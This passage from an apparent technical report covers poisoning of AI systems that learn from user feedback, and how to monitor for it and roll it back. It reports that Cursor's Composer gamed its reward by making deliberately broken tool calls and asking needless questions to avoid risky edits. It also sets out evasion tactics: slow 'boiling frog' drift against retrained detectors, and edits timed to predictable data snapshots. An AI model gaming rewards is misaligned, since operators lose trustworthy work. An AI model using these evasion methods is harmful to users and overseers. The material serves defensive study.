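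OpenAI took two days after finishing its release to recognise the problem. At full pace, Cursor could release nine or ten checkpoints in that time, and 24 in the five days from the start of OpenAI's release to the end of the rollback. If Cursor's staff reacted no faster than OpenAI's, a bad change could pass through many checkpoints before anyone removed it.

### Two faults in the reward

Composer twice learned to earn better rewards without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

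Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, shows why this pays. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward of 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, $-0.25$ when a user rejects it, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model does better by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%, which is what Cursor wants from autocomplete. In Composer, the model could similarly avoid a loss by making a broken tool call, but that meant abandoning the user's task. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company discovered it.

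The second, subtler fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model got no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. These are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage the model from asking too many. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, and the company changed the reward before the rate could collapse.

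Cursor has not published how many hours or checkpoints passed before it caught either fault, so its record shows the pace of updates but not how its detection delay compares with OpenAI's. The drop in edits suggests that at least some affected checkpoints passed the tests and reached users.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. Those reactions should help when a fault annoys the people who supply the feedback, but they didn't stop the needless questions, which Cursor's staff had to correct. They would help even less against a coordinated group that deliberately rewarded bad behaviour.

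### What an attacker would still need

Neither company's experience shows that a coordinated group could steer its model. GPT-4o's ordinary users tended to favour agreeable answers, so their ratings pushed in the same direction across a huge number of conversations. An attacker would have to produce similarly consistent ratings without those users' help, and would have no control over how much weight the operator gave the ratings. Composer's faults came from the way Cursor calculated rewards, and no user had to do anything unusual to cause them.

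A group attacking a coding model could reward bad code only if the model had written it. The group would also need to supply enough of the feedback to influence the model. Tab receives over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. To supply 1% of them, a group would need 46 automated accounts that each sent one request every second without a break.

That is a small number of accounts, but they would be conspicuous, and many requests produce no suggestion to accept or reject. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough, because none of the training experiments on hostile feedback used a system like Cursor's.

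Frequent updates would help attackers in one respect, by letting a group adjust its feedback to the latest checkpoint several times a day. Cursor's release tests might not stop a narrow attack, because they check for a general loss of performance, and the hostile ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments caused hardly any.

Each of Cursor's update cycles uses fresh feedback. If a hostile group changed the model and then stopped, honest users would supply nearly all the data for the next update, and their rejections might gradually undo the change. Nobody has published a test of how long that would take.

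### Update intervals since March 2026

Cassano confirmed in the Sequoia interview, soon after Composer 2 launched, that Cursor was still shipping a new version every few hours. The company was trying to shorten the interval while it worked out the best training settings. He expected the interval to lengthen again later, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users can't judge the result until the work is finished.

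Cursor does not appear to have published an interval since. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, focuses on simulated tasks and doesn't mention live training. It says the model was trained on 25 times as many simulated tasks as its predecessor. The model was still in service under the same name on 5 November, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026), but that name could cover hundreds of checkpoints or just one.

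Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI had bought Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the two companies trained that model together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers work with agents. This feedback path is much slower, since user behaviour can affect the weights only when a new model comes out. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) is dated 21 September, 75 days after the Axios report. Grok 4.6 came out in between, so the average is about five weeks per release.

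The Grok 4.5 announcement also disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Release tests can lose some of their value in this way without any attack.

| Product | Interval between updates | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | 1.5–2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect new data | September 2025 |
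| Cursor Composer | As short as five hours | March 2026 |
| Meta's social chatbots | About a month | August 2024 to April 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 to 4.7 | About five weeks | July to September 2026 |
| GPT-4o | About ten weeks | May 2024 to May 2025 |

Meta's process has a built-in delay because each new version goes through a seven-day A/B test. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased how many people used the chatbots and how much they used them. As with GPT-4o, a test of engagement doesn't show whether people are coming back for a good reason. But Meta rebuilds one of its training sets from recent conversations for each version, so hostile users' prompts would drop out of that set unless they kept sending them.

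Cognition, another maker of coding agents, takes a more gradual approach. According to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, it gave a small subset of users early access to an unfinished model and collected their feedback to tune the model's behaviour. This limits how many people a bad version affects, but a group that got into the preview would supply a much larger share of the feedback than it could after a full release.

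Cursor's pace still seems unusual for language models. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continual learning through memories and revised instructions as already arriving, and routine changes to a model's weights as a harder step. It lists poisoning and rollback among the problems companies need to solve first.

Some companies are also getting faster at repairs. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) describes how Airbnb's engineers came to fix faults in live language models within a day. Their delays had come from checking whether a change made the model better or worse, so they built more reliable tests and used smaller updates to fix narrow problems.

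## How often to check a system that learns from users

OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o two days after finishing the release, while Cursor tests every new checkpoint before it goes live. Whether either pace is fast enough depends on how quickly the system can drift, because a check helps only if the operator can act on the result before the drift does serious harm.

### The basic rule

Suppose drift starts just after a check. The operator has to wait for the next check, work out whether its result shows a real change, and then repair the system. All of this has to fit into the time the drift takes to reach a harmful level:

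$$\text{check interval} + \text{time to recognise drift} + \text{time to act} < \text{time to reach harm}.$$

The first two terms add up to the longest possible detection delay.

Drift usually starts too small to detect, so operators have less time to respond than the formula suggests. In the running-average example with a 5% attacker share, drift reached the harmful level of 0.2 after 51 updates. If a check can't detect drift below 0.1, the operator misses the first 23 updates and has only the last 28 in which to respond. With hourly updates, that is 28 hours. An operator who needs four hours to confirm a problem and, like OpenAI, a full day to restore the old version would use all 28, leaving no time to wait for a check. If restoration takes ten hours, a check every 14 hours is just enough. With the same ten-hour restoration but an update every five hours, the 28 updates take almost six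 days, and a check every five days is enough.

How often to test a system should therefore depend on how often it updates. A daily test of weights that change every ten weeks mostly repeats the same measurement. When Cursor's Composer is updating at its fastest pace, a weekly test would miss more than 30 checkpoints. One product may need several schedules, since a chatbot can combine weights that change monthly with a shared memory that changes in every session.

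| Feedback path | When behaviour can change | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | When a new checkpoint goes live, every five hours to ten weeks | Before every release |
| Clicks | About once a minute in the fastest recommenders | Continuously, using running totals |
| Shared memory | In the next session that reads the store | Whenever an agent writes an entry |
| Retrieved posts | Once a search engine indexes the page, sometimes within a day | At least daily, with fresh searches |

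The window of 28 updates exists only because each update moves the estimate only a little. A model that trains on ten weeks of ratings at once can absorb a whole attack in a single update, so only a test before release will catch it in time. A recommender that updates every minute goes through 1,440 updates a day, and a test after each one with a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 72 false alarms a day.

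### How many test prompts a check needs

The simplest check of a chatbot puts a set of test prompts to it and counts the bad answers. Suppose the approved version answers badly 5% of the time and the operator wants to notice a rise to 10%. The count varies by chance, so the operator has to accept some false alarms and some misses. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise, which statisticians call the test's power. The number of prompts is then

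$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the normal rate of bad answers and $p_1$ the raised one. The constants come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.10$, the formula gives about 150 prompts. The operator expects seven or eight bad answers and raises an alarm at about 12.

One check in 20 gives a false alarm, so an operator who runs this test on a new checkpoint every five hours will get a false alarm about every four days. If each one stops releases for a day while staff investigate, releases will be stopped roughly a fifth of the time for no reason. The test detects a real rise to 10% after 1.25 checks on average, or about six hours.

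Cutting false alarms to one a month takes fairly few extra prompts, about 250 per check instead of 150. Detecting small changes takes many more, because the number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the size of the change. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100 prompts.

Narrow attacks are even harder to detect, because a set of 150 general prompts probably won't include any about the small company that a hostile group wants to defame. The operator could write 150 prompts for each of 100 topics, but with a 5% false-alarm rate per topic, every check would produce five false alarms on average. Bringing the overall rate back down to 5% would take about 380 prompts per topic, or 38,000 every five hours. Most operators would have to choose a few topics to check, such as those where attackers have the most to gain or where the number of ratings has just jumped.

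### Adding up weak evidence

A test that looks at each checkpoint alone throws away information. Three slightly bad results in a row mean more than one, even if none of them would trigger an alarm. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of bad answers in check $t$, and $k$ is an allowance slightly above the normal number. The operator raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a chosen level $h$.

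With 150 prompts, the approved version gives 7.5 bad answers on average. If the operator sets $k = 9$, the total keeps falling back to zero while the system is healthy. Suppose the rate then rises to 7% and the next five checks find 11, 8, 13, 12 and 14 bad answers. The total after each check is 2, 1, 5, 8 and 13, so an alarm set at $h = 12$ goes off on the fifth check.

The choice of $h$ trades false alarms against delay. These are approximate averages for one check every five hours:

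| Alarm level $h$ | Time between false alarms | Delay if the rate rises to 7% | Delay if the rate rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 days | 28 hours | 9 hours |
| 12 | 12 weeks | 41 hours | 13 hours |
| 16 | 13 months | 54 hours | 16 hours |

Each increase of four in $h$ multiplies the time between false alarms by more than four, but adds only about 13 hours to the delay in detecting the smaller rise. CUSUM with $h = 12$ gives fewer false alarms and detects a rise to 7% sooner than an operator who looks at each check alone and raises an alarm at 16 bad answers. That operator would get a false alarm about every eight weeks and take more than three days, on average, to notice the rise.

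CUSUM is weak against an attacker who stays below the allowance. With $k = 9$, the total rarely climbs far if the attacker keeps the rate of bad answers under 6%. The operator can lower $k$, but only by accepting more false alarms or using more prompts. CUSUM also needs a fixed normal rate. If the operator keeps recalculating that rate from recent checks, slow drift will raise both the normal rate and the allowance.

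### Attacks on a moving baseline

Security researchers measured this weakness long before chatbots learned from ratings. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector that monitors traffic on a large computer network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few main patterns in the traffic, and raises an alarm when new traffic doesn't fit them. The operator retrains the detector every week because normal traffic changes.

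An attacker who wants to flood a victim with traffic undetected first sends extra traffic along the same route, so that the detector learns to treat that kind of variation as normal. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% after one week in which the extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, and half after one week with an increase of about 18%.

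A patient attacker could do it with much smaller steps. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water heating, the attacker increased the volume by only 5% each week. After three weeks the detector missed half the floods. With weekly growth of 15%, it missed over 70%. Before each retraining, the operator removed everything the detector flagged, but the detector had already learned from the previous week's hostile traffic. The researchers simulated the traffic for this test because the real network varied so much from week to week that the detector often worked badly even without an attack.

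The follow-up paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), developed a defence that replaces the usual calculation with one less affected by extreme values. It roughly halved the success of one-week attacks. Some retrained detectors are also harder to mislead. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that autoencoders protecting industrial control systems were more robust. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal readings and flag those they reconstruct badly.

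An operator who compares each chatbot checkpoint only with the previous one is open to the same attack. Suppose hostile ratings raise the rate of bad answers by half a percentage point per checkpoint. The rate would go from 5% to 10% in ten checkpoints, or 50 hours at Cursor's fastest pace. Detecting a single step would take about 25,000 test prompts per version. Detecting the full increase by comparing the tenth checkpoint with the original would take only about 340 per version.

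The operator should keep a fixed reference version and compare every new checkpoint with both it and the previous checkpoint. Because the system is supposed to change, legitimate differences from the reference also accumulate. The operator can limit the reference comparison to behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving correct facts about a set of companies, and replace the reference only after a thorough review. If the system had already drifted when the operator chose the reference, the comparison will not reveal what had gone wrong by then.

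### Attacks on a known timetable

Attackers can also exploit the timing of an operator's data collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone could plant false text in the copies of Wikipedia that many developers use to train language models. Wikipedia publishes these copies as snapshots because it doesn't let developers crawl the live site. Volunteers undo about half of all malicious edits within five minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the snapshot program copies the page. But an edit that is still there when the program reaches the page stays in that snapshot for good.

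The timing was easy to predict. English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and published live progress reports. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at nearly the same speed each time, and took almost a day. If $t_i$ is the time at which a program copies article $i$ and $t_0$ the start of the snapshot, then

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{previous}} - t_{0,\text{previous}}).$$

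Carlini and colleagues estimated the previous snapshot times from the public edit history by finding which edits the last snapshot included. Most of their predictions were within 30 minutes, and they allowed for roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty about the true times. About 32% of the reversals they studied came more than an hour after the edit, which is long enough for many well-timed edits to survive until the snapshot.

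Editors may revert an attacker's change if it is made too early, and it may miss the snapshot if it is made too late. The researchers estimated that an attacker with the best timing could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, for ethical reasons, and cautioned that Wikipedia's limits on editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep a real attack well below these levels. However, their estimate gives the attacker only one try per article.

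User ratings have the same weakness if the operator closes each batch of training data at a predictable hour. A hostile group can submit all its ratings in the last few minutes, when staff have the least time to review them.

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day. They calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles from a randomly timed edit, given an average review time of two and a half hours. Or it could hold each snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defence works well if attackers keep restoring their edits from new accounts, choose pages that few people watch, or make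 changes that look correct to a human reader.

Holding back user ratings works in the same way and gives the operator time to find an attack before it affects anyone, but it means the model trains on older data. A one-day delay hardly matters to a model that gets new weights every ten weeks. At Cursor's fastest pace, though, the model would be training on user responses to a checkpoint almost five versions old, and Cursor updates so often in order to avoid training on outdated responses.

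Unpredictable checks help most when an attacker can hide the evidence. Suppose an operator searches for false posts at noon every day. A group that knows this can publish a post just after noon and delete it at 11 the next morning. If the search index updates quickly, the post will mislead users for most of the day undetected. If the operator instead checks at random moments, once a day on average, a post that is up for 23 hours goes undetected with probability $e^{-23/24}$, or 38%. The group's chance of avoiding detection five days in a row is below 1%.

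Random checks alone would sometimes break the basic rule. If they average one a day, about 5% of the gaps between checks are longer than three days. It is safer to check at every update, or at the fixed intervals the rule requires, and to add random checks.

### What the ratings can reveal before an update

Testing a system's answers can reveal drift only once a changed version exists. Hostile ratings arrive earlier, so an operator who updates the weights every ten weeks may have weeks to find those ratings before the next update.

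The first thing to watch is how many ratings each account leaves. An account that rates hundreds of answers a day stands out, but some enthusiasts rate that many too. A careful group will spread its ratings over many accounts, and then the number of ratings per topic is more useful. In the earlier example, a small company received 50 honest ratings and 200 hostile ones. The hostile ratings made up only 0.02% of all ratings but multiplied the company's total by five.

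Averages for the whole service can hide a change that is obvious within one group of users. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 10,000 ratings a day on its product recommendations, including 100 from accounts less than a week old, and half of all ratings are positive. A hostile group then opens 200 new accounts, which leave one rating each in place of 200 ordinary ratings from older accounts. If 90% of the hostile ratings are positive, the overall share of positive ratings rises from 50% to 50.8%, which could easily be chance, but the share among new accounts jumps to 77%.

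Other signs of coordination include accounts that open in the same few days, rate the same answers or become active at the same minute. None of these proves hostility, since a class of students trying the product for the first time would show all of them. Attackers can also look like ordinary users, as the vote-rigging experiments on Chatbot Arena showed. Meta's filters for trolls in BlenderBot 3's data got worse results than no filter when users mislabelled only subtle insults. These signs are better for choosing which ratings to hold back for review than for deleting ratings automatically.

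An operator who suspects certain accounts can train two small models, one on all the data and one without those accounts' ratings, and compare their answers. Hillel and colleagues needed less than an hour on one processor to train a model on 2,000 ratings. Both training sets should include the ordinary data, because poisoned examples can look harmless without it, as they did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment.

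Systems that search the web need different signals. In their position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the source and rank of every page an application retrieves, along with a digital fingerprint of the text, so that the operator can see when a page suddenly changes. They also suggest looking for a single document that dominates the results of unrelated users' searches. A good encyclopedia article might do that too, so the operator would still need to check the document. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry, the usage data that operators rely on for monitoring, as a threat, which is a reason to keep these logs where neither users nor the agents can edit them.

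### Caps on each account's influence

A cap on ratings per account limits the damage even when the operator never identifies the attackers. If an attack needs 200 ratings, a group needs 20 accounts when each can contribute ten, and 100 accounts when each can contribute two. The benefit depends on how hard it is to open an account, so a cap works better alongside a rule such as ignoring ratings from accounts less than a month old. That rule also excludes ratings from honest newcomers.

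A cap on ratings per user discards more honest ratings than one might expect, because a few people usually leave most of the ratings. For example, 9,000 honest users might leave one rating each and another 1,000 might leave 20 each, for a total of 29,000. A hostile group with 20 accounts might leave ten ratings per account, all about one company.

| Rule | Honest ratings kept | Hostile ratings kept | Attacker share |
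|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 29,000 | 200 | 0.68% |
| Two per account | 11,000 | 40 | 0.36% |
| Two per account on any one topic | 29,000 | 40 | 0.14% |

The simple cap cuts the hostile dose by 80% but the attacker share only by about half, because it also discards 62% of the honest ratings. If the share decides whether an attack works, the operator loses a lot of honest data for a modest gain. The discarded honest ratings also come from the heaviest users, who may be the most likely to notice a wrong answer.

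A cap per topic discards much less honest feedback in this example, because the heavy users rate 20 different topics and lose nothing. In practice, some honest people care about one subject, such as a doctor who asks a chatbot only about drugs, and the cap would reduce their influence on the subject they know best. The operator also has to sort ratings by topic, and a group could try to word its prompts so that they are sorted into different topics.

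Caps slow an attack by forcing the group to recruit more accounts or wait for more updates, though they can't prevent one if accounts are easy to get. Under the basic rule, each extra day before the drift becomes harmful gives the operator another day to find it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, but it does not specify how often developers must check them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so most ordinary chatbots and recommenders fall outside these rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. Where appropriate, they must also be able to prevent, detect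 and respond to data poisoning. The article describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, which may not cover registered users pressing an ordinary rating button. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Lawmakers postponed the Annex III date from 2 August 2026, the original date given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

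## Restoring a system after drift

Restoring an old checkpoint undoes drift in a model's weights, but hostile input can survive in other parts of the system. If the operator misses it, the restored model may drift again.

### What to restore besides the weights

| Part of the system | How it keeps the attack going | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Gives high scores to hostile answers in later training | Load the version from before the attack, or retrain it on cleaned ratings |
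| Feedback log | Feeds the hostile ratings into the next training run | Keep suspect entries out of training |
| Recommender tables | Rows for promoted items keep their inflated scores | Load old rows, or relearn them from cleaned clicks |
| Shared memories | Agents retrieve planted entries, and records of acting on them | Restore a clean copy of the store |
| Search index | Returns planted pages and old previews of them | Remove or block the pages and clear the previews |
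| Drift detector | Treats hostile traffic as normal | Restore the detector and its baseline |

A poisoned reward model is especially easy to miss because users never see it. It can also keep strengthening an attack after the hostile input has stopped, as in the experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues.

In a recommender, honest users' clicks can also prolong an attack's effects. In CoSimRec's simulation with music data, 1,120 fake interactions produced up to 28,000 extra appearances of the promoted items in users' lists. If ordinary users clicked on 5% of those, they would add 1,400 clicks to the log, more than the attackers did. Deleting only the fake interactions would leave those clicks in place. The operator would also have to discount honest clicks on the promoted items, or discard everything from the period of the attack.

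### How the log brings the drift back

In the running-average example, 5% of the inputs were hostile and the estimate reached the harmful level of 0.2 after 51 updates. If the operator restores the original estimate of 0 and then trains on the stored inputs to recover what honest users had taught the system, the estimate returns to 0.2 after the same 51 updates.

The drift can return much faster than it first developed. With an update every five hours, the original attack took 11 days because the system had to wait for the inputs to arrive. Replaying those inputs takes only processing time, so at one hour per update the drift can return in about two days, without further action by the attackers.

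Deleting some of the hostile inputs may be enough. If the operator finds and deletes 80% of them, the attacker share falls from 5% to about 1%, the ceiling on the drift falls to about 0.10, and the estimate never becomes harmful. But in some of the language-model experiments, the number of hostile inputs mattered more than their share. If a group left 1,000 hostile ratings and the operator deleted 80% of them, the log would still contain 200, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiments.

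### How long to keep old versions

A version is certain to be free of the attack only if it is older than the first hostile input. Drift may start later than that, because ratings can wait for an update or accumulate for a while before they change the system's behaviour. If the first hostile input arrives at time $t_0$, drift starts at $t_1$ and the operator recognises it at $t_2$, the operator needs a version at least this old:

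$$t_2 - t_0 = (t_1 - t_0) + (t_2 - t_1).$$

The first term on the right is the length of the attack before drift starts, and the second is the detection delay. The archive has to reach back at least as far as the longest plausible total. The operator should also stop deleting old versions as soon as an investigation begins.

Suppose a group submits ratings for a week before a model starts to drift, and the operator takes two more weeks to notice. A system that saves a checkpoint every five hours produces about 101 in those three weeks (504 hours), all of them suspect, so the operator needs to restore the 102nd most recent.

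Keeping all of them may take a lot of storage, but the operator can thin out the older ones:

| Checkpoints kept | Number | Extra learning lost in this rollback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 102 | At most 5 hours |
| The latest ten, then one in five | 29 | At most 25 hours |
| One per doubling of age (5, 10, 20 … 640 hours) | 8 | 136 hours |

The second option cuts the archive by more than 70% and loses at most about one more day of learning. The third shows an ideal archive at a single moment. In practice it needs more than eight checkpoints, because checkpoints keep ageing and the operator can't recreate a deleted one.

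The longest plausible delay is hard to estimate. Twitter acknowledged Turkey's fake trends four years after they began. An operator can prepare for such cases by keeping one checkpoint a month for several years, which adds only 12 checkpoints a year. The feedback log and copies of the memory store should go back as far as the checkpoints and include the time of each entry.

An operator can find the last good checkpoint by testing the middle one for the bad behaviour, discarding the half of the archive that the result rules out, and repeating. With 102 checkpoints this takes about seven tests, if the bad behaviour persisted once it appeared. It may still be safer to restore an earlier checkpoint than the last one that passes, because in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a backdoor that clean training had suppressed returned after more poisoning.

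### Letting models from different months vote

Old versions can also limit an attack while it is going on. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure attacks by time instead of by the number of hostile inputs. They define two quantities:

$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

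Here $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last period of data collection, and $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the periods of the first and last hostile changes to the data. If collection ends in December and the attackers were active in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two.

Attackers may add or remove any number of examples at any time. The key assumption is that they can't forge timestamps. A company that records when each rating reaches its own servers can probably trust those timestamps, but upload dates on other people's websites may be less reliable.

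The temporal aggregation defence trains a new classifier in each period on data from the last $n$ periods. It keeps the latest $k$ classifiers and gives the answer that most of them vote for.

Suppose the periods are months and an attack has an earliness of at most $\tau$ months, where $\tau$ is no larger than $k$. Only the newest $\tau$ classifiers can have learned from hostile data. Let $v$ be the number of older classifiers that vote for the current answer, and $v'$ the number that vote for some other answer. The attack can't have changed the result if, for every other answer,

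$$v > v' + \tau.$$

The right-hand side is the most votes the other answer could get if the attackers controlled every suspect classifier. Equality is also enough if ties go to the current answer.

For example, suppose seven classifiers vote on a headline's category, and the attack has an earliness of at most two months. Of the five older classifiers, four vote for politics and one for travel. Even if the attackers control both of the newer ones, politics wins by four votes to three. If the attack could have an earliness of three months, the attackers may also control one of the four politics votes. Travel could then win by four votes to three, so the guarantee no longer holds.

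This argument doesn't depend on the number of hostile inputs. A million false headlines in December could give attackers complete control of the classifier trained on that month's data, but that classifier would still have only one vote. Attackers can get more votes only by continuing the attack for more months, not by opening more accounts. The protection fails when more than half of the classifiers are suspect. With 24 monthly classifiers, that happens once the earliness exceeds 12 months, even if all the older classifiers agree.

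A second theorem covers attacks of limited duration that may have happened at any time. An attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ classifiers, because each classifier learns from $n$ months of data. A two-month attack can therefore affect up to two classifiers if each learns from one month of data, and up to seven if each learns from six months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017, which the classifiers sorted into 41 news categories. They used the first 36 months only for training. For each of the remaining 35 months, the classifiers learned from earlier months and then voted on that month's headlines. Wang and Feizi did not run any attacks, but used the votes to calculate how long an attack would have to last to change each correct answer.

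With 24 classifiers trained on one month each, the method guaranteed the right answer for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks with an earliness of up to 8 to 11 months. It did the same against attacks that lasted up to 6 to 9 months, whenever they happened. That share can't be very high, because even without an attack, a single classifier trained on the latest month was right only 54.09% of the time.

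Wang and Feizi describe the loss of accuracy from voting as minimal, but it could be larger for subjects that change quickly. When they trained a single classifier on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month, its overall accuracy fell only to 53.15%, but its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%. On travel, it rose from 52% to 62%. Older classifiers would probably also vote badly on world news.

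The extra computation can be small. The operator trains one new classifier per period, as in ordinary retraining. In the test, all the classifiers shared a language model that turned each headline into numbers, so that model had to process each headline only once.

This defence is harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes text instead of choosing one of 41 labels. An operator could perhaps train separate reward models on different weeks of ratings and use their median score, but Wang and Feizi tested only classifiers.

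After an attack, the operator can also use the vote counts to work out how early the attack must have started to be able to change a suspicious answer, and therefore how far back to look.

### Rolling back, retraining or unlearning

A full rollback removes everything the system has learned since the restored version was saved, including what it learned from honest users. In the running-average example, the last 101 updates account for 64% of the current estimate, and 95% of the inputs in those updates were honest.

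Retraining without the suspect data keeps more of what the system learned from honest users but takes longer. It may also be a poor substitute for learning from fresh feedback, because the stored ratings apply to answers from older versions of the system. Its main weakness is that the operator has to find the hostile data first.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested retraining when the operator has found only some of the manipulated data. Attackers had manipulated 1% of the training data in their experiments, and retraining did not remove the harm even with 80% of the manipulated examples left out.

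Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the remaining examples do more damage when they resemble one another. If attackers put the same small pattern on many images and give them all the same wrong label, a few leftover examples are enough to teach the model the pattern again. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so the leftovers affect little beyond those particular images. A coordinated campaign that repeats one false claim is probably closer to the shared-pattern attack.

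For a narrow attack, the operator may not need to identify every hostile rating. In the earlier example, a small company received 200 hostile ratings and 50 honest ones. If the operator can tell which ratings concern the company, it can discard all 250, which removes the attack and loses only 50 honest ratings.

A third option, machine unlearning, edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, ideally with far less computation than retraining. Much of the research began with privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, but an operator could also try to use it to remove the effects of hostile ratings.

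*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million weights. Each method was given every poisoned example, which a real operator would seldom have, and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Even so, no method consistently matched retraining on clean data.

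The results depended heavily on the type of attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the training data, had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%:

| Repair method | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Retrain without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Continue training on clean images | 86.7% |
| Retrain only the last layers | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training on the poisoned images | 10%, the same as guessing |

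Continued training on clean images, which seems to be a low-cost repair, typically failed against targeted attacks even when general accuracy recovered. These attacks make a model wrong about a few chosen inputs. Hostile users who want a chatbot to repeat one false claim are running a targeted attack, so an operator who checked only general accuracy could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

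Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples, so undoing them takes more training steps. They also seem to move the weights nearly at right angles to the direction clean data would, so more clean training hardly affects the change. Tests on simple linear models supported both explanations, but the researchers did not confirm them in full neural networks.

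A common check on unlearning can also give false reassurance. It tests whether someone can tell from the model's output that a particular example was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then hid random noise in some training examples and looked for traces of it in the model. They found that no method had fully removed those examples' influence from the image classifier.

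Some newer methods work better, at least on images. Goel and colleagues found one exception to the general failure, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights most important to the known poisoned examples. It removed one type of backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) presents a version that cut the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

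Schoepf and colleagues later found that Potion failed on less regular errors. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the model and removes the influence of the known bad examples from the original neurons. It then retrains the model on all the data, steering the bad examples' influence into the new neurons, and deletes those neurons. This can remove the effect of bad examples that nobody has found.

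REM was tested with 1,000 corrupted training images and three kinds of corruption, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images identified. On average, models repaired with REM classified 81% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 54% for models retrained without the identified images. Both were about 90% accurate on clean images. These were small image classifiers, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot trained on ratings. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success at removing poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

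Even successful unlearning might not last in a system that keeps learning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from which an unlearning method called RMU had removed hazardous abilities. Ten unrelated examples were enough to bring most of the abilities back. The study tested abilities rather than planted claims, but an operator who relies on unlearning should still repeat the tests after every later update.

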